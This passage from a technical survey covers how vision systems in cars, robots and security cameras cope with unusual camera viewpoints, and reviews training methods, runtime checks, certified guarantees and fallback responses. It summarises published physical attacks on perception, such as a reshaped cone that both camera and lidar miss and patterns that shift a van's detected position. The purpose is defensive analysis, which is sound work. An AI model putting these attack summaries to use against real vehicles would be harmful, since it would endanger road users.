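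All these tests used fixed sets of pictures. Nobody ran a new search against the retrained models, so the results don't show how well the models would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Cars whose cameras have moved

Research on driving mostly concerns a practical problem for manufacturers. A model trained on images from a sedan's cameras may do badly on an SUV, where the cameras sit higher. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in models that mark objects on a map seen from above. They used a simulator to create 36 datasets with different camera yaws, pitches and heights, totalling 1.8 million images.

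Their remedy is to transform images recorded by one vehicle to look as if another vehicle's cameras had taken them, and to train on the result. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. On average, the method recovered 14.7% of the IoU that a model otherwise loses on a new vehicle. If IoU had fallen from 0.40 to 0.20, for example, the method would raise it to only about 0.23.

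*VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) got better results with an end-to-end driving model. While the model learns to drive, it also learns to reconstruct each scene in 3D with Gaussian splatting. It can then render the scene from randomly chosen camera positions and train on those images alongside the real ones. A network produces the reconstruction in a single step, without fitting each scene separately.

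Hashimoto and colleagues tried to avoid the extra views. They started from World4Drive, which coped badly with moved cameras, and added a 3D foundation model, a large network already trained on many other images to estimate depth and shape. This network supplies a 3D position for every pixel, as well as some of its internal features.

The table gives the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and then the share of planned paths that led to a collision. SparseDrive is an existing driving model with no special protection.

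| Model | Original cameras | Pitch −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m, 0.08% | 0.96 m, 0.23% | 0.87 m, 0.54% | 1.01 m, 0.30% | 1.27 m, 0.31% |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.70 m, 0.11% | 0.69 m, 0.11% | 0.69 m, 0.14% | 0.72 m, 0.13% |
| World4Drive | 0.48 m, 0.26% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 1.06 m, 1.29% | 5.01 m, 5.44% | 7.10 m, 6.40% |
| World4Drive with 3D foundation model | 0.49 m, 0.32% | 0.69 m, 0.21% | 0.63 m, 0.42% | 0.90 m, 0.46% | 6.61 m, 5.21% |

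VR-Drive was the steadiest, and its extra training did not make it noticeably worse with the original cameras. The collision rates are especially informative. The planner that receives no images beat every camera-based model on distance, but its collision rate was 0.19%, higher than VR-Drive's in every condition. This suggests that VR-Drive was using its cameras to avoid obstacles. However, rates this low are based on few collisions, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

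The 3D foundation model helped greatly when the cameras were higher or lower, but not when they were further forward. Most of the improvement came from its internal features. Adding only these features to World4Drive reduced the error with lowered cameras from 5.01 m to 0.78 m, though it raised the error with the original cameras from 0.48 m to 0.58 m. Using only the new depth estimates left the error with lowered cameras at 5.27 m. The method needs no extra training views, but the car has to run a second large network while driving.

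The benchmark used five preset camera shifts and no attacker. Hashimoto and colleagues also gave their model the true new camera positions, whereas after tampering a car's software would normally still have the old ones. Their test with the old positions comes closest to tampering, but all six cameras had moved forward together, and an attacker is more likely to turn just one.

None of these methods helps much with objects at unusual angles. Raising a camera by a metre changes its line of sight to a truck 20 m away by only about 3 degrees. A model that copes perfectly with that change could still fail to recognise a truck on its side, unless its training included trucks in such poses.

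### Robots that learn from several cameras

A robot should make the same movement whichever camera it sees the scene through. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* builds this into the training. A simulator renders the same moment of a demonstration from the usual camera and from a moved one, and the computer reduces

½ · (‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ · ‖v₀ − v₁‖²

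Here u is the demonstrated movement, and v₀ and v₁ are the model's predictions from the two cameras. (Strictly, all three are steps in a process that turns random noise into a movement.) Suppose the right movement is 10 cm and λ is 0.1. Predictions of 8 and 12 cm give a total of 5.6, while two predictions of 12 cm give 4, even though the errors are the same size. The extra 1.6 comes from the last term, which penalises the model specifically for reacting to the camera's position.

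Most of the benefit came from training on more camera positions. On the moved-camera tasks of LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 16.8% after training with one camera, 79.8% after training on the paired views without the last term, and 87.2% with the full method. The full method did not reduce success with the usual camera, which was 94.2%. But the paired views must show exactly the same moment. When the researchers compared predictions from mismatched moments, success with moved cameras fell to 25.8%.

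The method therefore has demanding data requirements. The simulated training used 338,575 pairs, and a real robot needs several synchronised cameras during the demonstrations, which rules out most existing recordings. The researchers recorded demonstrations with three such cameras, then tested the robot from three new camera positions. It completed 67 of 90 attempts, compared with 48 without the last term. Taking headphones off a stand remained difficult, with 14 successes in 30 attempts.

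The test cameras in the simulation came from the same range of positions as the training cameras. When the researchers left parts of that range out of the training, the last term helped with unseen distances, rotations and sideways positions. But the term made the robot less successful when the camera was raised by 15 degrees after training at only 8 degrees.

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that predict both the robot's movement and the next camera image. Only the predicted movements should agree across cameras, because the images should look different. If the training forced the images to agree too, it would shrink the difference between them to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its true size, or a ninth for the paper's λ of 2. The predicted image would be a blurred average of the two views.

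For cameras further to the side than any in the training, the agreement term increased the success rate from 63.8% to 76.0%. A second training run gave a similar gain, but neither run showed a benefit for unseen positions within the training range. On one set of tasks, the agreement term lowered success by 40.4 points when the camera was both far to the side and raised. This serious weakness has little effect on an average over random camera positions, but an adaptive attacker would look for it.

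Huang and colleagues also found that a wrist camera can make a robot look more robust than it is. One model completed 80.5% of the moved-camera tasks with both cameras working, 66.6% with the external camera blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. A high score on these tasks may therefore show only that the model hardly needs the camera that moved. This helps if an attacker can reach only the external camera, but not if they can cover the wrist camera.

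*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead tells the robot's model where its cameras are. A separate network takes images from any number of cameras, along with each camera's position and orientation, and combines them into a fixed-size description. It learns to do this by predicting what other cameras would see. The robot's wrist camera provides many of the training views without extra effort, because it moves with the arm. The robot's usual model, π0.5, then receives the description as an additional input.

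In simulated two-armed tasks, VersaCamVLA's success rate fell only from 53.4% to 52.6% when the cameras were in unseen poses, while that of ordinary π0.5 with the same number of cameras fell from 48.9% to 32.9%. On a real robot, π0.5's success rate fell from 41.7% to 13.3%, while VersaCamVLA's rose from 53.3% to 58.3%, presumably by chance. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the two were almost identical, with VersaCamVLA at 95.9% and π0.5 at 95.8%. The training ran on eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors.

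Han and colleagues sampled the new camera poses from a set range and did not search for the worst one. Their method also needs accurate pose numbers for every camera. If someone secretly turns a camera, those numbers will be wrong, and the team did not test this. Cross-view training may suit that situation better because it doesn't use pose numbers.

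## Checks and safeguards while the system is running

Even after training, a system still fails from some views, and training can't help it detect that somebody has turned a camera. A car, robot or security system can also check its own readings while it runs, for example by comparing a camera with another sensor. The right check depends on the attack, because an unaltered truck seen from a bad angle, a pattern that changes as a car passes and a turned camera leave very different traces.

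### Adding lidar and radar

A solid truck reflects lidar's laser pulses from any angle, even if the camera software misidentifies it. Radar works similarly with radio waves. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, is therefore a natural defence against adversarial viewpoints. It should also help against the moving illusion, since a printed pattern barely changes the vehicle position that lidar measures. Ju and colleagues list fusion as a possible defence but did not test it. Fusion does very little against a lenticular sign, because lidar would correctly detect a flat plate but could not show which picture the car should rely on.

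The benefit of adding a second sensor depends on how often both sensors miss the same obstacle. Suppose the camera software and the lidar software each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. If they always miss the same obstacles, adding lidar doesn't reduce the number missed.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a way to make cameras and lidar fail together. Stickers change an object's colours, which hardly affects lidar, but the object's shape affects both sensors. The team used full knowledge of the detectors to reshape a traffic cone slightly, so that it looked worn or damaged. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. Neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected the altered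 cone in any frame, so combining their results could not help.

The team also 3D-printed the cone, and a real lidar on a vehicle missed it in 107 of 108 frames. On a miniature road, the camera and lidar both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, compared with 1 of 20 for an ordinary cone. The team did not test the cone by driving a real automated car at it.

The cone is not a viewpoint attack, because it works from many angles. But lidar detectors are usually neural networks too, so, like the camera software, they may fail to recognise a truck on its side. A car could avoid this problem by braking for any large group of lidar points in its lane, without first identifying the object. It would then sometimes brake needlessly, for example for a cloud of spray.

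Cao and colleagues suggest that radar, or extra sensors in different positions, might make their attack harder, though not impossible. Extra positions on the same car help little against an adversarial viewpoint because they are too close together. Two cameras 2 m apart see a truck 20 m away from directions less than 6 degrees apart, while Dong and colleagues found that the ranges of viewing angles where image classifiers failed were often tens of degrees wide.

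Researchers recommend sensor fusion more often than they test it. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 proposed it as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked fused systems, and three of those disrupted the combined result by attacking a single sensor. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into recorded camera and lidar data, and the software accepted them in 342 of 400 scenes. They added the objects digitally, so the test leaves out the hard part of fooling two real sensors in the same place at the same moment. Their detection network was also originally designed for lidar alone, so the false images may have contributed little.

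A fused system also needs a rule for when its sensors conflict. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer real ones, but a false detection by the camera can stop it by itself. Requiring both sensors to detect the obstacle prevents such stops, but the car will miss more real obstacles. In the moving illusion, both sensors would detect the van and differ only on its position, so the defence works only if the software gives lidar's position priority over the camera's.

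### Does the object move like what it seems to be?

A camera-only car has to check its images against each other. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduced PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its movement. A small neural network takes only the sequence of boxes that the tracker has drawn around the object and predicts the object's class from their shape and motion. If the detector labels the object "person" but the boxes are wide and move like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

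An adaptive attacker can also try to change the shape of the bounding boxes. To make this harder, Man and colleagues gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. A "person" who keeps pace with a car at 50 km/h then looks suspicious, even if the box is tall and narrow like a real person's.

PercepGuard only checks whether an object's label fits its motion, so it can't help when the detector misses an object completely. It might flag a moving van labelled "person", but it wouldn't catch a parked truck labelled "shed", because a shed doesn't move either.

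Attacks that shift an object's position without changing its label are much harder to catch. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack* tested PercepGuard on one: *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used objects placed near a parked car to shift its detected position slightly, so that the prediction module expected it to move. The results differ enormously from those for wrong labels:

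| Attack | Detected by PercepGuard |
|---|---|
| Wrong label, attacker unaware of the check | up to 99% |
| Wrong label, adaptive attacker | 85.6% |
| Wrong label, adaptive attacker, speeds added (simulation) | 99% |
| Wrong label, real screens and projectors | 43 of 45 attacks |
| Small shifts in position (lidar) | 4 of 400 scenes |

The moving illusion belongs with the last row. Against one detector, Ju and colleagues shifted an SUV's apparent position by an average of 0.18, 0.37 and 0.70 m in three consecutive frames. If the frames are half a second apart, as the labelled frames in nuScenes are, the false sideways speed rises from about 0.4 to 0.7 m/s. A car changing lanes also averages 0.7 m/s sideways if it moves 3.5 m in five seconds. Their design penalises jumps, so a check that looks for jumps is unlikely to detect the attack.

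The lidar study proposes checking an object's apparent movement against vehicle dynamics, the ways a vehicle can physically move. This might work against the illusion if the patterned van is parked, because a van can't slide sideways without rolling forwards or backwards, and the pattern keeps its detected heading nearly unchanged. If the van is travelling at 50 km/h, however, drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s requires a heading change of only about 3 degrees, which can easily be hidden by ordinary measurement error.

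Other checks compare different descriptions of the same object. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's identity using its estimated parts, and reports that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier work on object tracking. That figure doesn't apply to an unaltered truck, which has no perturbation. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from one model with the outlines from another. This should help if only one model misreads an object from a given angle, but views that cause one model to fail often cause others to fail too, and the check can't detect a mistake that both models make.

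For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their repeating patterns. They propose using the similarity scores the software calculates when it matches points between the two images. With a repeating pattern, several matches may score almost equally well, so the software can flag the distance as unreliable.

### Has someone moved the camera or damaged the lens?

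When a camera turns, all the fixed objects in its picture shift together. A security system can store the positions of door frames and kerbs and compare each new picture with them. A robot arm can use a printed marker bolted to the table in the same way. In the earlier example of a camera knocked 5 degrees, a marker near the cup would shift by about 21 pixels, which is easy to measure. The check needs to run throughout the task, since someone might turn the camera halfway through.

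A moving car has no fixed background for comparison, but its software can check the sensors against each other. The edges of a lamp post in the camera image should line up with the lidar points from the same post, and images from neighbouring cameras should match where their views overlap. If a camera turns by 1 degree, an object 50 m away shifts by about 0.9 m on the car's map, a quarter of a typical lane's width. If many objects show the same mismatch, the software can infer that the camera has turned and either correct its stored pose or stop using it.

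Lens damage is harder to find in advance, because the scratches that He and colleagues studied show up only under a small, bright light. A garage could shine a small lamp at each lens cover from several angles and look for streaks. On the road, lidar would expose some of the worst distance errors that the streaks cause.

### Taking a second look

Moving the camera is the most direct defense against an adversarial viewpoint, because the error disappears when the object is seen from an ordinary angle. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) counters adversarial patches with recurrent feedback, in which earlier observations influence how the system handles later ones. The same approach should work for an unaltered object seen from a bad angle, if the camera can move far enough.

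The farther away an object is, the farther a camera has to move to see it from a different angle. A robot's wrist camera has to move about 26 cm to change its view of a cup half a metre away by 30 degrees. For the same change, a car 30 m from a truck would have to move about 16 m, mostly sideways. But the car can only keep driving towards the truck, and by the time the angle has changed much, it may be too late to stop.

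A fixed security camera can't move to get a second view, but another camera on a different wall can provide one. Someone who stands side-on to one camera may be facing the other. Two views can also expose a lenticular sign, which, unlike an ordinary sign, shows different pictures from different directions. Moving the camera doesn't by itself prevent the moving illusion, because that attack needs the viewpoint to change.

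### The AD² attack detector

Sahu and colleagues, who tested how camera attacks affect two complete driving programs, also built an attack detector called AD². It takes the current and previous pictures from three cameras with overlapping views and looks for disagreement between cameras or abrupt changes over time. It then labels the current pictures as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the image data.

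The AD² detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 normal ones. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, about 0.3% of the 50 milliseconds between frames. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was right 98.1% of the time and took 0.26 milliseconds per check.

The detector scored perfectly, with no false alarms in 1,780 checks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 checks a second. The test used the same simulator and three attacks as the training, though on a different route, and the team assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Two other methods, which look for unusual pictures without learning what an attack looks like, recognised blur perfectly but could not separate the other attacks from normal driving.

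None of the three attacks is a viewpoint attack. When a truck is parked at a bad angle, the camera images are still sharp, agree across cameras and change smoothly over time, so AD² would probably not detect a problem. It may be better at detecting a turned camera, which disturbs the overlap between neighbouring views, but the detector would need training on examples.

### Guarantees against small camera movements

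A detector can miss an attack that nobody anticipated. Certified robustness instead gives a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer stays the same for every camera movement within a stated limit.

In 2022, Hu and colleagues developed camera motion smoothing, which applies randomised smoothing to the camera's pose. Ruan and colleagues later used randomised smoothing with VIAT. Camera motion smoothing needs a 3D map of the scene to render the slightly different views it classifies. At 1,000 views per decision, as in the VIAT guarantee, a camera running at 20 frames a second would need 20,000 classifications a second.

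The successor, pixel-wise smoothing, adds random noise to the pixels instead of varying the camera's pose. The computer must then calculate how much a camera movement could change the pixels, but it doesn't have to produce new views for every decision. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this type of work to robots. It aims to bound the movements a robot's model could output, since even a small change in movement may spoil a grasp.

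Formal verification covers every possible picture within a set limit, so it removes the small chance of error that comes with smoothing's random samples. But the limits can be extremely small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark by Hu and colleagues with camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A knock that turns the camera by 5 degrees rotates it 20,000 times as far. The benchmark's pictures measure only 32 by 56 pixels, and its networks have four or six convolutional layers. The sampled guarantee by Ruan and colleagues covered 27 degrees of yaw on average, though for a different model and different objects.

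*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) avoids complex simulation by using a formula that links the camera's pose directly to each pixel's value, then calculating how far those values could change. A homography describes how the picture of a flat surface changes as the camera moves, so it suits the study's main example, a network that classifies runways. The method revealed weaknesses to camera motion in that network. Homographies are much less suited to a parked van, because different sides of the van come into view as the camera moves.

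All these guarantees concern whether the model's answer stays the same, not whether it is right. They therefore help much more against vibration or a slight knock to the camera than against an angle an attacker has chosen because the model fails there.

### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe response. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller with prepared actions, such as parking safely, but leave it to future work. A robot arm can usually stop safely unless it is holding something over a person, but a car that stops suddenly in traffic can cause a crash.

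Slowing down gently is often a better first step. With the half-second response and firm braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 m from 30 km/h. If the car normally detects an obstacle at 30 m, it can detect it up to 2.4 seconds late at 30 km/h and still stop in time, compared with 0.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

Slowing down also need not endanger the driver behind. If the car slows to 30 km/h at 1.5 m/s², and a driver following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before slowing at the same rate, the gap shrinks from about 14 m to just under 6 m. This avoids the collision that emergency braking caused in the earlier example.

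Unfamiliar views are difficult to detect. Low confidence is a poor guide, because models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. More simply, a robot can be set to measure its camera's pose and not start if the pose is outside the range used in training. This check detects a camera that has been turned, but not an object, such as a cup, that has been placed at an odd angle.

False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. Suppose 1 in 100,000 objects that a car tracks is part of an attack, and a check detects 99% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary objects. The check would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every attack it catches. A car that stopped for each one would be unusable, but slowing slightly or comparing the object with lidar data might still be practical. Location-based thresholds for security cameras involve a similar trade-off between missed people and false alarms.

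Handing control to the driver is little use for an obstacle 30 m ahead, because a driver who needs five seconds to take over at 50 km/h travels 69 m first. A robotaxi that has already slowed or stopped can send its camera images to a remote operator to check. In tests by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time recognised objects in unusual poses almost perfectly, so an operator should have little trouble recognising an overturned truck.

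An attacker can also trigger this caution. Ju and colleagues already exploit it to make a car brake or give up overtaking. A system that stops for any unfamiliar view would make such attacks easier, because the attacker would need only an unfamiliar view rather than one the model gets wrong. A sofa standing on end at the roadside might be enough. Someone could also nudge a security camera every night until the guards start ignoring its alarms.

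A company can make this kind of attack less rewarding by keeping each interruption short. If an operator can confirm within seconds that the sofa is outside the lane, the car can continue and the company can tell its other cars to ignore the sofa. But a single object on a busy street could still cause dozens of cars to request help at once, and a coordinated group could place many such objects.
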